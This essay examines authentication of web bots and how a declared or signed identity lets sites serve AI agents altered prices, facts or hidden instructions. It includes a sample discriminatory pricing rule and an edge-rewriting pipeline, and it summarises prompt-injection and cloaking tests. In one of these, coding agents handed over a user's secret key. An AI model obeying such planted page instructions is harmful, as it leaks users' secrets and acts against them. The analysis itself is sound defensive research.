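At the IETF's session on authenticating bots, held in Madrid on July 21, 2025, the companies in favour wanted different things. The session's automatically generated minutes, *webbotauth* (2025), list no consumer organisation among the presenters.

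The BBC mainly wanted control over its journalism. Needham and Craig said that bots made about 23% of the requests to www.bbc.com, even though the BBC used its robots.txt file to try to keep them out, but warned that poor identification made the scale hard to judge. Some bots overwhelmed the BBC's smaller servers, and others answered questions with its content and sent few readers back. Staff had to research each bot by hand, and few bot makers published the addresses their bots used. The BBC also wanted to know each bot's purpose, so that it could treat a crawler collecting training data differently from an agent answering a question. It hoped that better control over access would bring it new customers too.

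Google's anti-abuse team was more concerned with the users behind each agent. It wanted to track each user's reputation under a pseudonym, so that a few bad users wouldn't spoil the service for everyone, and said it didn't need or want users' authoritative identities. It also wanted a way for sites to tell an operator that a visit had been abusive. Eventually, it hoped to see the whole chain when one agent delegates work to another.

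The minutes record less about the other companies. If the topics follow the order of the speakers, Cloudflare discussed controls for site owners, Spiral discussed how software identifies itself, Vercel discussed protection from bots, and OpenAI discussed how agents interact with sites. Participants were already worried that the work would push people towards a few large services.

Because the working group's scope leaves out reputation tracking, sites and security companies have to build the reputation systems that Google wanted for themselves.

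### Identity and intent

As Reyzelman objected, a site that knows who is visiting still has to decide whether to let them in. This applies to the card tester, whose 300 requests to the checkout could all have valid signatures. Browserbase wrote that signing would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents, but a signature shows at most that Browserbase is willing to vouch for the request.

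The BBC also can't tell from a bot's declared identity what will happen to an article after the bot has fetched it. PC Gamer quotes Cloudflare's complaint that site owners can't tell whether a page is going into one private report or into a model for a million users. An operator can use separate names for separate purposes, as OpenAI does with GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, but sites have to trust the operator to keep the collected pages separate.

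A site can hold an operator responsible without knowing its intentions. If agent.example's users keep testing stolen cards, a shop can restrict the service, and an operator with a lot of business to lose will probably police its users. Google made this argument in Madrid, noting that bad users damage an operator's reputation. The argument is convincing for established operators and for abuse that a site can see. It doesn't help with a newly registered domain, or with an operator that secretly trains a model on pages it fetched for another purpose. Signatures can therefore help sites hold some operators accountable, even though they don't show that an operator is trustworthy.

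A missing signature doesn't show bad intent either. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots, divides agents into good ones that disclose what they are, good ones that don't, and malicious ones. It put Muse in the second group in September 2026, shortly before Meta began signing some of its requests.

### Newcomers

Some critics fear that a standard for authenticating bots will eventually force every bot to authenticate. Nottingham reports their concern that this would make it harder to introduce new bots and could concentrate some markets in fewer companies. Others think sites would gain too much power over how people use the web, including their use of accessibility tools or their own agents. People also disagree about whether sites or bots hold more power now. Some value bots as a check on powerful sites, but some bots are powerful enough to dictate terms to sites.

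Signing is voluntary under the current draft. A new operator needs a domain, a pair of keys and some software, which cost far less than its own block of IP addresses. Small operators also stand to gain the most from a reputation they can keep when they change cloud providers. These points largely answer the complaint that signing itself favours rich companies.

Signing could still become compulsory in practice. If enough sites challenge unsigned bots, new operators will have to sign regardless of what the standard says, and sites won't recognize their names. Nottingham asks what could limit the harm if sites come to require authentication by default, but leaves the question open. This part of the objection stands, but it is a prediction about what sites will do.

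### Approval programmes

Few shops have time to research every domain that signs a request, so intermediaries do it for them. As Lee explains, Cloudflare checks that bots are open about who they are and what they do. Agent Community calls the system both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. It says that to be listed, an operator must apply, comply with Cloudflare's policies and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes inactive bots from the list and restores them when their traffic returns.

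The traffic requirement is particularly hard for new agents to meet. If many sites block an agent because they don't recognise it, it will struggle to get the traffic it needs for approval. An agent that people use only for Christmas shopping might also lose its approval every spring.

Large companies can also help write the rules. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (September 2026) introduced an "Accountable" designation for crawlers that serve both search and AI training, as part of a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. This let publishers stay in search results while refusing to let their work be used for AI training. Publishers might not have gained this option without the companies that run the big crawlers, but smaller operators may now have to meet a standard that four large companies worked out.

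Cloudflare says in its defence that site owners make the final decision. According to AiSeek, the controls in Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) let an owner allow a supported personal agent, block it, or block it only on pages with ads. Akamai, Amazon and HUMAN also verify signatures, so Cloudflare can't shut an operator out of the whole web.

This is only a partial answer. Site owners get individual settings only for the agents that Cloudflare supports, and many will probably accept the suggested settings. Because so much of the web is behind its network, Cloudflare can cause serious problems for an operator it rejects, and applying to its competitors as well means more work for a small company. This is the strongest of the three objections. The draft protocol lets the suitcase shop check agent.example's key without anyone's approval, but most small shops will leave that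 job to the company that already filters their traffic.

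## How a declared identity can select altered content

To serve an agent altered content, a site must recognise the agent and have a second version of the page. The agent's declared identity lets the site recognise it, and companies already sell tools for delivering the second version.

### From recognition to a different page

Suppose agent.example's signed request for the $200 suitcase reaches the shop. The shop's software checks the signature and records the verified domain. A rule then uses the domain to choose a price:

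```
if verified_domain == "agent.example":
    price = 230
else:
    price = 200
```

The server writes the price into the page and sends the page with status code 200. If the agent had declared itself through a user-agent string or a published address, the first line would check for a name or an address instead, and the rest would stay the same.

Sites can use rules like this honestly. Edge Network's *verified agents*, the documentation for a bot-checking service, includes sample code that sends verified agents to an interface for software and passes along each agent's domain. The same code would work if that interface gave different prices from the normal page.

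The shop doesn't have to write the second version by hand. Butcher (2025), in *Thwarting AI Bots with Edge Content Rewriting*, describes a system that Butcher's software company, Fermyon, built to generate it. Akamai's Bot Manager first scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. People go to the real site, and bots go to a rewriting program without any sign of the detour. The program then works in four steps:

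1. It fetches the current page from the real site.
2. It finds the part to change by its label in the HTML, such as a block marked "price".
3. It replaces that part with fixed text, or has a language model write a replacement.
4. It sends the result to the bot and keeps a copy for later bots, for a day or so.

Because the program starts from the current page, the photos, stock levels and delivery times stay accurate, which makes the false price more convincing. Butcher's system has to work from a probability, but a valid signature would give it a nearly certain answer and the operator's name. Akamai lists "serve alternate content", along with blocking and delaying, among the actions Bot Manager customers can choose for each type of bot.

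### What a site can change

Prices are only one possibility. The suitcase shop could alter its page in at least six ways:

| Change | What the agent gets | What may happen to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $230 instead of $200 | She pays $30 too much |
| Fact | A claim that the suitcase fits in any aircraft cabin | She has to check it in at the airport |
| Omission | The reviews, minus those about broken wheels | She buys a suitcase she would have avoided |
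| Ranking | Search results with the most profitable suitcases first | She never hears about the better ones |
| Hidden instructions | Text telling the agent to add insurance to the order | The agent buys something she didn't ask for |
| Decoy | Invented suitcases, meant to waste a scraper's time | She gets a useless answer |

Hidden instructions can do more harm than other alterations because they may direct the agent to act outside the shop. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) reports a test of such an attack on an internal website. People who opened the site saw ordinary technical documentation, while agents got a different page with instructions to prove their identity by supplying a secret key stored on the user's computer. In Zychlinski's design, an agent that complies then receives the real documentation, so the user sees a finished task and suspects nothing. The attack worked on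 Cursor, a coding tool, with each of the three models tested: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test covered only one site and three models from 2025, so it can't show how often today's agents would comply.

A careful model may refuse to hand over a secret key because the demand is suspicious, but it has no such reason to doubt a price of $230, which is plausible for a suitcase. The agent could look up prices at other shops, but those don't show what this shop charges people today. Asking again doesn't help either, because the shop will recognise the agent and send the same page. Butcher counts this consistency across repeated bot visits as an advantage of keeping copies.

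### "Providing different content to bots"

People working on bot authentication have discussed this use openly, and Nottingham lists "Providing Different Content to Bots" among the reasons for authenticating bots. A site might give extra information to a bot it trusts, and remove or change information for a bot it doesn't. Nottingham found current practice hard to establish, but anecdotes suggested that sites more often give bots less information. Nottingham's example is a site that doesn't want bots to have its prices because it considers them commercially sensitive.

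Nottingham expects controversy when a site alters content without the bot's agreement. Some people defend a site's right to decide what it says to each audience, while others worry about the loss of transparency, particularly when the site is powerful.

A site's case for serving altered content is strongest when the visitor is a competitor. Butcher describes small retailers that scrape well-known shops' prices to undercut them slightly, and a shop owes these retailers no help. It could refuse their requests, but the error code would reveal that the shop had spotted the scraper, which may then return in disguise. Butcher also describes a writer who wants AI models to recognise their authority without training on their stories. Blocking the models would prevent both, so the writer could send a summary instead, although they could label it openly as one.

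These arguments apply less well to a customer's agent. A false price that frustrates a competitor would mislead someone trying to buy a suitcase, and the shop could protect itself by refusing the agent instead. A signature also doesn't show whether an agent is working for a customer or a competitor, because both can hire the same agent service.

The first version of Nottingham's *Use Cases for Cryptographic Authentication of Web Bots* (2025) stated that signatures could enable "such discrimination" much more reliably than IP addresses if they identified individual bots. The April 2026 version omits that sentence. Nottingham probably did not change position, since the revision also dropped the matching sentences about what cryptography could do for the other uses. The paper has no official standing at the IETF, and Nottingham let it expire in October 2026.

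The working group does back the protocol draft. Meunier and Major include a table showing what each of Nottingham's uses requires. To serve an agent different content, a site only has to recognise the web address where the agent's keys are published, without the additional checks that tie the keys to a domain. Nottingham thought that most sites would also want to connect the bot with a real company or person. The two views are compatible because a shop can single out an address without knowing who is behind it, but needs to know more to decide whether to trust the operator.

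### When altering a page pays

Altering a page is risky for the shop if a person sometimes gets the altered version by mistake. A customer who sees $230 at lunch and $200 in the evening may complain, post screenshots or shop elsewhere. The shop's profit therefore depends on the precision of its rule, which is the share of visitors classed as agents that really are agents.

Let *G* be the shop's average gain when an agent gets the altered page, *L* its average loss when a person gets it, and *p* the precision. A fraction *p* of the altered pages go to agents and the remaining 1 − *p* go to people, so the average profit per altered page is:

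*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive when *p*(*G* + *L*) is greater than *L*, so altering the page pays when:

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose that one in 15 agents that see the higher price buys the suitcase. The extra $30 then earns the shop an average of $2 per view. If each person who sees the higher price costs the shop $50 in refunds and lost business, the threshold is 50/52, or 96.2%. The shop needs more than 25 agents for every person shown the higher price by mistake.

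These figures are invented, and the threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*. A page with hidden instructions may look normal to a person who receives it by mistake, so *L* might be just $1. With the same $2 gain, the threshold would be 33.3%, and a crude guess about who is an agent could be enough. A famous retailer might lose $5,000 from bad publicity, which would raise the threshold to 99.96%.

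The three methods of declaration compare with the 96.2% threshold as follows:

| Method | Who else might trigger the rule | Does it meet the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Impostors, which are still programs, and the few people who change their browser's string | Almost certainly, if the rule looks for an agent's exact name |
| Published IP range | People whose requests pass through the same addresses | Probably, if the operator uses the addresses only for agents |
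| Signed request | Somebody with a stolen key or a copied signature | Yes, by a wide margin |

The user-agent string has surprisingly high precision because precision measures only whether the visitor is an agent. A scraper posing as OAI-SearchBot still counts as an agent, and it won't complain about the price as a person might. However, the few people who change their string include researchers and journalists who want to see what agents see, and one of them could cost the shop far more than $50.

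The shop with a 96.2% threshold therefore gains little from the extra precision of a signature. That precision matters more to a retailer with so much to lose that one mistake in a thousand is too many. No method removes the risk that the agent's user later opens the page and sees $200, so the shop has to deduct the cost of that risk from *G*.

A rule can also be profitable even if it misses most agents, including the many that send only an ordinary browser's user-agent string. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used marker text on test websites to trace which visitors supplied AI chatbots with content. Some chatbots collected pages under generic strings, and many seemed to take content from search engines instead of visiting the sites. A rule that matches agents' names would miss all of these. The shop would make less profit in total but just as much on each altered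 page.

### Google's crawler as a precedent

Search engines faced this problem long before AI agents did. Google's search crawler, Googlebot, is named in its user-agent string and uses recognisable IP addresses. *Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) examined how dishonest sites exploited this.

Researchers obtained ten cloaking programs from underground forums, at prices from $167 to $13,188. The six most sophisticated checked visitors' user-agent strings and IP addresses. Four of the ten also looked up the hostname for a visitor's IP address in DNS, a method Google recommends to honest sites for verifying its crawler. Cloakers could subscribe for $350 a year to a list of 54,166 IP addresses used mainly by search engines, which was updated twice a day.

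Invernizzi and colleagues visited 135,577 web addresses from Google's search results and ads. They loaded each one three times with each of 11 combinations of browser and network, and trained a classifier to separate cloaking from harmless differences such as mobile layouts. For searches related to luxury brands, 11.7% of the addresses in the top 100 results cloaked against Googlebot. Among ads for health products and mobile software, 4.9% did.

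The researchers chose these subjects because scammers favour them, so the figures don't describe the web as a whole. They are also a decade old and don't describe today's search results. Cloaking sites used other clues besides Googlebot's declared identity. They checked for Google's address or user-agent string in 14.3% of the cloaked search results, and in 22.4% they tested whether the visitor could run JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive.

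The sites also usually showed Googlebot a harmless page and showed people counterfeit handbags or a scam. They made their money from people and misled the crawler only to get listed. But a site can profit directly from deceiving an agent that shops for somebody.

Five of the six researchers worked at Google, and an agreement with the company let them send requests from its internal network. Without that access, they could have copied Googlebot's user-agent string but not its IP addresses, so they would have missed any cloaking that depended on those addresses.

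### What outside auditors can check

Anyone can test a rule based on user-agent strings by copying the agent's string. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) used this method to measure how many popular websites block AI crawlers. The researchers loaded the 10,000 most popular sites in an automated browser with an ordinary Chrome string and excluded 1,487 that refused it. They then revisited the rest using the names of two Anthropic crawlers and compared status codes and page lengths. They concluded that 14% of the 10,000 sites blocked the crawlers by name.

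*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) applied a similar test to news sites and found that about a quarter of both reputable sites and sites known for misinformation blocked ClaudeBot. Both studies looked for refusals, but an auditor could use the same comparison to look for altered prices.

Both also chose crawlers without published IP ranges. When an operator publishes its addresses, a site can ignore the user-agent string and check the address instead, and *Somesite I Used To Crawl* acknowledges that its method can't measure this. An auditor's own address can also affect the results. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites earlier research in which sites dropped connections or altered content because the scanner's network had a bad reputation. The 2026 study therefore ran all its tests of each site from a single address so that differences between addresses wouldn't distort the comparison.

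Signatures make the problem worse because an auditor without agent.example's private key can't sign a request as agent.example. If the suitcase shop charges $230 only when it has verified that signature, an auditor who copies agent.example's user-agent string gets the normal $200 page. The auditor may then report that the shop treats agents fairly, which is worse than having no result.

A consumer group auditing the shop could still ask agent.example to find the suitcase's price, then open the same page in an ordinary browser to compare the two prices. Amazon's AgentCore Browser allows a cleaner test because its customers can load the page with signing on and then off, keeping everything else the same. However, this would only show how the shop treats Amazon's browser service.

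Such tests are much harder to run on 10,000 sites. The group would need an account with every operator it covered and would have to pay for the agents' time. Many agents also return an answer written by a model instead of the page itself, so the group would have to check that the model hadn't misread a price. Operators could check far more easily, since they have the keys and the original pages. Outside auditors would depend on operators to run the checks and publish the results, including any that embarrassed a business partner.

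### What signatures add to published addresses

Sites can already identify many automated visitors by their published IP ranges, which auditors can't imitate. Lindahl (2025), of the web archive Common Crawl, wrote to the working group that address lists were easily available for many of the larger good bots, and included data on 16 lists from nine organisations, among them Google, OpenAI, Apple, Perplexity and Mistral. A shop that wants to deceive these organisations' declared visitors could download the lists today.

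Signing adds little risk of altered content for a company that sends all its agents' requests from its own published addresses, because websites can already recognise those addresses. It adds more risk for a small operator on rented servers. If a shop targeted that operator by address, it would also alter content for unrelated visitors, and its list of addresses would soon be out of date. If the operator signs its requests, the shop can recognise them from any address.

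The same applies to agents that run in a user's own browser. A website can't distinguish their visits from the user's own by address, but it could by signature. Small operators and browser-based agents therefore give up the most protection by signing. Small operators also gain the most from a portable reputation, so deciding whether to sign is hardest for them.

Signatures could make selection easier for the shop too. It wouldn't have to collect lists from each operator or keep them up to date, because the agent's request includes the key's location.

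### Singling out one operator

With a rule tied to a single domain, the shop charges agent.example's users $230 and everyone else, including users of other agents, $200. The shop would make less money than if it overcharged every agent's users, but would be less likely to get caught. A consumer group that tested only the best-known agent would find nothing wrong, and so would a user who checked the price with a second agent.

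A website's motive would probably determine which operator's agents it targets. A shop could overcharge more customers by targeting a large operator's agents, but the operator might notice the higher prices and stop recommending the shop. A small operator has less power to retaliate. A publisher in a licensing dispute might send poor summaries only to the other company's agents.

An attacker might also want to know which model is reading the page, because different instructions can fool different models. Zychlinski points out that an attacker can identify a model by sending it particular questions and studying its answers, then tailor the attack to its known weaknesses. The operator's name may narrow the list of possible models before the agent has read anything, though some operators use several.

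Undeclared agents don't entirely escape this kind of targeting. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found distinctive technical and behavioural traits in the traffic of six agent frameworks, the software on which developers build agents. But a framework may serve many operators, while a signature can be traced to one operator's keys. A signature can even identify a single product if the operator follows Meunier and Major's advice for distinguishing two of its agents, which is to give each its own key and directory. A shop could then overcharge users of the operator's shopping agent while showing its research agent the normal price.

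## Documented cases of different content for AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Nobody appears to have caught a live shop secretly charging AI agents more than people. Researchers have shown on their own test sites that altered pages can mislead agents. Many live sites treat agents differently, but mostly by refusing them, charging them or sending them simpler pages. The hidden manipulation that security companies have found on live sites seems either to target search engines or to appear on pages that everybody receives.

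### Demonstrations on test sites

In October 2025, SPLX, a company that tests the security of AI systems, built websites that sent AI agents a different page from the one people saw. *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (SPLX, 2025) describes two experiments in which the sites selected the page by checking the visitor's user-agent string. Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, with ChatGPT built in.

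One site showed ordinary browsers a pleasant portfolio for an invented designer, Zerphina Quortane. Visitors that identified themselves by names like ChatGPT-User or PerplexityBot instead received a profile accusing her of sabotaging products and behaving unethically. Atlas and other AI tools repeated the accusations, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity warned that anything was wrong. However, using an invented person made the deception easier, because no other website contradicted the false profile.

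In the other experiment, SPLX asked Atlas to score five job candidates from their online résumés. For one candidate, Natalie Carter, the server sent agents a version with grander job titles and extra claims of leadership. Atlas gave her 88 out of 100, the highest score. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people saw, she scored 26, the lowest. SPLX supplied those résumés as downloaded files instead of web pages, so the format changed as well as the wording. But the other four candidates got identical scores both times, which suggests that the new wording made the difference. SPLX published one ranking for each version and didn't say how many times it ran the test. The result shows that the trick can work, but its success rate is unknown.

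SPLX advises companies to demand bot authentication from their suppliers. That would not have prevented either result, because a signature identifies the agent to the site but does not let the agent see what the site sends to people.

A month earlier, Zychlinski had published the test in which a documentation page asked agents for a secret key. The page also explained how to find the key, which should have made the request more suspicious, but all three models complied. Zychlinski lists several signals a server could use to recognise an agent, including published names and addresses, traces left by browser-automation software, and behaviour such as filling in a form instantly, but doesn't say which the test server checked. The number of runs is unreported here too.

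Zychlinski works for the software security company JFrog. JFrog's *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents* explains why a separate page for agents is harder to find than hidden text. A security scanner can find text hidden in a page that everyone receives by reading the page's code. But if the server sends the text only to agents, the scanner gets a clean page unless the server mistakes it for an agent.

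### Where altered text ends up

These demonstrations tracked a page only until it reached the agent that requested it. Two larger studies from 2026 examined what AI services do with pages afterwards, and both found that text sent to one visitor can reach many other people.

For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, researchers registered 20 web domains and built a site on each about an invented person or company. Every site had ten blanks for details such as a home town. The server filled them differently for each visitor, so one crawler might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. The server treated each new combination of user-agent string and network as a new visitor, and it sent returning visitors the same details. The sites received 4,042 distinct visitors.

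After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the invented people and companies. They counted a match only when a chatbot's answers contained at least two details sent to the same visitor, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. They obtained matches for 18 chatbots:

| Chatbot | Visitor whose details appeared in its answers |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's search crawler |
| Claude | The crawler of the search engine Brave |
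| Perplexity | Perplexity's own crawler and Googlebot |
| Grok | Googlebot and visitors that looked like ordinary browsers |
| Kimi | Googlebot and visitors using many different browser names |

Ten of the 18 chatbots returned details sent to search engines' crawlers, and six returned details sent to what appeared to be ordinary browsers. A site that altered its pages only for Anthropic's declared crawlers might therefore have missed Claude's users in this test. Altering them for Googlebot could have misled people using Perplexity and Grok as well as Google.

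The researchers then took ten sites offline and used robots.txt to ask all bots to stay away from the other ten. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning invented details from both groups. The study covered only small, new sites, and the details were harmless, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot would repeat a claim that better-known sources contradict.

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI services fetch a page again each time somebody asks about it. Between September and November 2026, they put several secret codes in each test page and logged every request to their servers. One account asked a service for one code, then a different account asked for another code on the same page. If the second answer was right and the log showed no new request, the service must have reused its stored copy.

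The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs reused a previously fetched copy of the page in every completed trial, while Google's Gemini fetched the page again each time. The ChatGPT and Claude apps also shared pages between separate users in all three tests of each app.

If the suitcase shop sends one of these services a page with a price of $230, the service may quote $230 to other customers without visiting the shop again, so the shop could earn the extra $30 several times from one altered page. The shop would also have less control over who saw the price. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's answers began to reflect changes to a page after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI could give outdated answers for a day or more. If the shop went back to $200 at noon, some agents might still quote $230 to their users that evening.

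### Refusals and decoys

Researchers have measured refusals of declared agents better than other kinds of differential treatment. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that 16.9% of reputable news sites blocked both of the Anthropic crawlers it imitated, compared with 9.8% of sites known for misinformation. Although these sites block crawlers openly, the difference could matter to users, because a declared crawler may have more trouble reaching reliable news than unreliable news.

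Some online merchants also refuse agents that identify themselves. For *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchants' sites with a simple program and an automated browser, both of which named themselves and their operator. At 105 sites (18.9%), neither could read the home page. The share was 8% for sports teams and venues, 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites. The researchers also examined four large merchants in detail, and three refused the declared clients at their offer pages.

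These figures probably overstate how often well-known agents fail, because a merchant that refuses an unfamiliar research program might still admit ChatGPT's agent. The survey used only declared clients, and some of the 105 sites may refuse all automated visitors, declared or not.

Some sites send unwanted crawlers decoy pages instead of an error. Cloudflare announced one such service, AI Labyrinth, in March 2025. When Cloudflare suspects that a visitor is an AI scraper, it adds hidden links to the page. These lead to a network of AI-generated pages about real scientific facts unrelated to the site. A crawler that follows the links wastes time and reveals that it is a bot, since a person is very unlikely to follow several hidden links in a row.

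Cloudflare says that AI Labyrinth does not serve decoy pages to crawlers the company has verified. Identifying itself can therefore protect a crawler from altered content when a site uses decoys against scrapers that hide their identity. But this protection depends on Cloudflare's approval, so a new operator can identify itself honestly and still look suspicious.

### Open formats and paid access

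In February 2026, Cloudflare introduced Markdown for Agents, which converts a site's normal page to Markdown before sending it to an agent that requests that format. The agent makes the request in the header that lists the formats it can handle. Markdown is a text format that marks headings and links with simple symbols, so a page is much shorter than in HTML.

Only the requested format determines which version is sent, so the agent doesn't have to identify itself. People don't normally see the Markdown version, but anyone can request it with a command-line tool and compare it with the page in a browser. Cloudflare converts the normal page to Markdown, so a $200 suitcase should have the same price in both versions. A dishonest shop could still write its own Markdown page with a higher price, and few people would see it.

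Markdown versions of web pages aren't yet common. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) identified 107 sites among the 10,000 most popular that returned Markdown on request, a count that excludes some sites from a pilot study. Not every agent can use Markdown either. Chen and colleagues sent OpenAI's service the same text under different format labels. It answered questions about text labeled HTML or plain text, but reported an unsupported format when the label was Markdown. A site that sent Markdown to every visitor identified as ChatGPT-User, even those that hadn't requested it, could therefore leave ChatGPT without a readable page.

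In July 2025, Cloudflare launched a system that let sites charge crawlers for access through HTTP 402 responses. To take part, crawlers had to register a key and sign their requests. A signature therefore helped determine what a visitor received, but the 402 response stated the price, so the crawler's operator could pay, refuse or complain.

### Pages optimised for AI agents

Marketing companies now help sites write pages for AI agents, much as they have long done for search engines. Adobe's *Optimize at Edge* describes a tool that changes a page's HTML on its way to AI agents but leaves the page unchanged for people and search crawlers. Adobe lists this "AI-only delivery" as a benefit.

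The tool appears to recognise agents by their user-agent strings. Adobe's *AEM Cloud Service Managed CDN (Fastly)* tells customers to test their setup by requesting a page with an ordinary browser's string and checking that the page is unchanged. The version for agents comes with an extra header containing an identification number. An outside auditor could copy an agent's string and look for the same header, at least on sites that don't also check IP addresses.

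Adobe has a reasonable argument for sending agents a separate version. Many sites load their main text with JavaScript after the page arrives, and Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's services couldn't read text loaded this way. An Adobe employee explained in October 2025, in a discussion below Adobe's *Why we created LLM Optimizer*, that the company assembles such pages in advance for agents. If the suitcase shop's reviews load through JavaScript, the assembled page gives an agent something closer to what a person sees.

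The employee also suggested adding lists of questions and answers, which could help human readers too. If the shop adds them to both versions, the substance stays the same, but if it adds a glowing summary of the suitcase only to the agents' version, it is using the same delivery method to send altered content. Adobe advertises the tool openly, but someone reading an agent's answer can't easily tell that a shop uses it. These product pages show that companies can buy separate pages for agents, but not how many sites use such pages to change facts or prices.

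### Differences that nobody intended

Agents often receive a different page by accident. To measure how often, Zhang requested thousands of pages in October 2026 with a simple program that downloads only the HTML, and again with an automated browser that can run JavaScript. Both sent desktop Chrome's user-agent string, so neither identified itself as automated.

The simple program received a status code of 200 for 60.2% of pages. An automatic classification labeled 20.9% of these apparently successful responses as missing the page's main content. Some contained only menus and an empty space that JavaScript should have filled. Others were CAPTCHAs, notices that access was blocked, or error pages that wrongly returned a 200 code. A closer review of some responses suggested that the 20.9% figure was somewhat too high.

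A website that blocks an agent does not always return an error code. If the suitcase shop sends a "Request blocked" page with a status code of 200, which normally means success, an agent that checks only the code may mistake the notice for the product page. An agent that runs a full browser avoids many of these failures, but not all. The automated browser also typically took 19.7 seconds per page, compared with 1.6 seconds for the simple program.

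Accidental differences also make deliberate ones harder to find. Zhang revisited web pages that had supported particular claims in 2023. When Zhang counted every response with status code 200 as the real page, 21.9% of the pages that loaded no longer supported their claims. After Zhang removed responses without usable content, the figure fell to 5.8%. Someone searching for altered prices would face the same problem, and could wrongly accuse many sites of cloaking because of a broken script or a CAPTCHA. Simple tests, mainly for very short pages and unexpected redirects, caught 86% of the unusable responses in Zhang's reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones.

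### Manipulation on live sites

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest search for manipulation aimed at AI, which looked for hidden instructions. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for phrases telling an AI model to disregard its task. After checking the matches, they confirmed instructions on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000, though a search for known phrases will miss some cases. Including two other sources, they found 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

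Most of these instructions were crude. More than half were meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from using personal information or copyrighted work, and about 3,100 were meant to make bots reveal themselves. There were 1,521 that promoted a product, source or person, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Some instructions had more than one purpose.

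About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a response that browsers don't display, such as headers and code comments. The sites may still have sent them to every visitor. The search used stored copies and didn't compare what different visitors received, so it can't show whether any site also practised cloaking. Khodayari and colleagues describe defences that send agents different content as recent and not yet widely adopted.

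The instructions seldom worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models followed them up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact. An instruction to disregard a task is easier for a model to recognise than a false price, so these rates don't show how well models resist altered facts.

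Security companies have found more serious attempts. In December 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, reported a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to approve it. One page contained 24 separate attempts. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack succeeding against a working ad-review system. By March 2026, it had also found pages designed to make agents carry out unauthorised payments.

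Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two more campaigns, which the security company Zscaler discovered. One imitated software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers first raised their sites' search rankings so that agents would find them. Both campaigns, like the advertisement, used the page's styling to hide the instructions. SecurityWeek reports that Google also searched Common Crawl for hidden instructions and found pranks, search-engine promotion, attempts to deter AI agents and some malicious attacks.

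The evidence of live cloaking against search crawlers is firmer. *Google Sees Spam, You See Your Site* (2026), by the website security company Sucuri, describes a hacked website whose server checked each visitor's user-agent string. Googlebot and other crawlers received pages with added gambling spam, while people, including the site's owner, saw the normal site. Sucuri found the code responsible, so its evidence doesn't depend on comparing two pages that might have differed by chance.

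Sucuri's *Malware Intercepts Googlebot via IP-Verified Conditional Logic* describes a more careful attack, in which the malicious code checked whether a visitor's IP address fell within Google's ranges. A visitor who only copied Googlebot's name would see nothing unusual. Both attacks targeted search rankings, but some chatbots also repeat text collected by Googlebot, so spam written for Google could reach people through an AI answer even if the attacker never thought about AI agents.

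### Which signals the sites used

The cases used these signals to decide who got different content:

| Signal | Cases | Different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | SPLX's two experiments | False profile and inflated résumé for AI agents |
| | Adobe's tool | Optimised pages for AI agents |
| | The hacked site that Sucuri examined | Spam for search crawlers |
| | News sites in *Is Misinformation More Open?* | Refusal of Anthropic's crawlers |
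| String and network | *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* | Different invented details for each visitor |
| IP address | The more careful malware that Sucuri found | Hidden content for Googlebot |
| Suspicious behaviour or fingerprint | Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth | Decoys for suspected scrapers |
| Requested format | Cloudflare's Markdown for Agents | The normal page in a shorter format |
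| Signature | Cloudflare's paid access, at its launch | A price, then the page after payment |
| Not specified | Zychlinski's test | Request for a secret key |
| Apparently none | Hidden instructions that Khodayari and colleagues and Unit 42 found | Possibly the same page for everyone |

None of these cases involves a site using a valid signature to decide when to serve secretly altered content. One likely reason is that dishonest sites don't need signatures yet. Few agents sign their requests, and a site that wants to deceive ChatGPT's declared fetcher can look for its name in the request.

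The absence of cases is still weak evidence that no site does this, because none of the studies could have triggered a rule based on OpenAI's signature. Zhang sent Chrome's user-agent string, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues used clients with their own names, and Khodayari and colleagues relied on stored copies. Some attackers already exclude impostors with malware that checks Google's addresses, and they could do the same with AI agents by checking a signature.

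## Prices and results that vary by device, browser or location

Online shops varied their prices and search results by visitor long before AI agents started shopping. In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014) distinguish price discrimination (showing people different prices for the same item) from price steering (showing them different products, or the same products in a different order, for the same search).

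The suitcase shop is discriminating on price if it charges iPhone users $210 for its $200 suitcase. Showing Mac users a $350 suitcase first, while still charging everyone $200 for the cheaper one, is steering. Steering works because people tend to buy what they see near the top of a list. It is hard to spot because many shops sort their results by something vague like "Best Match".

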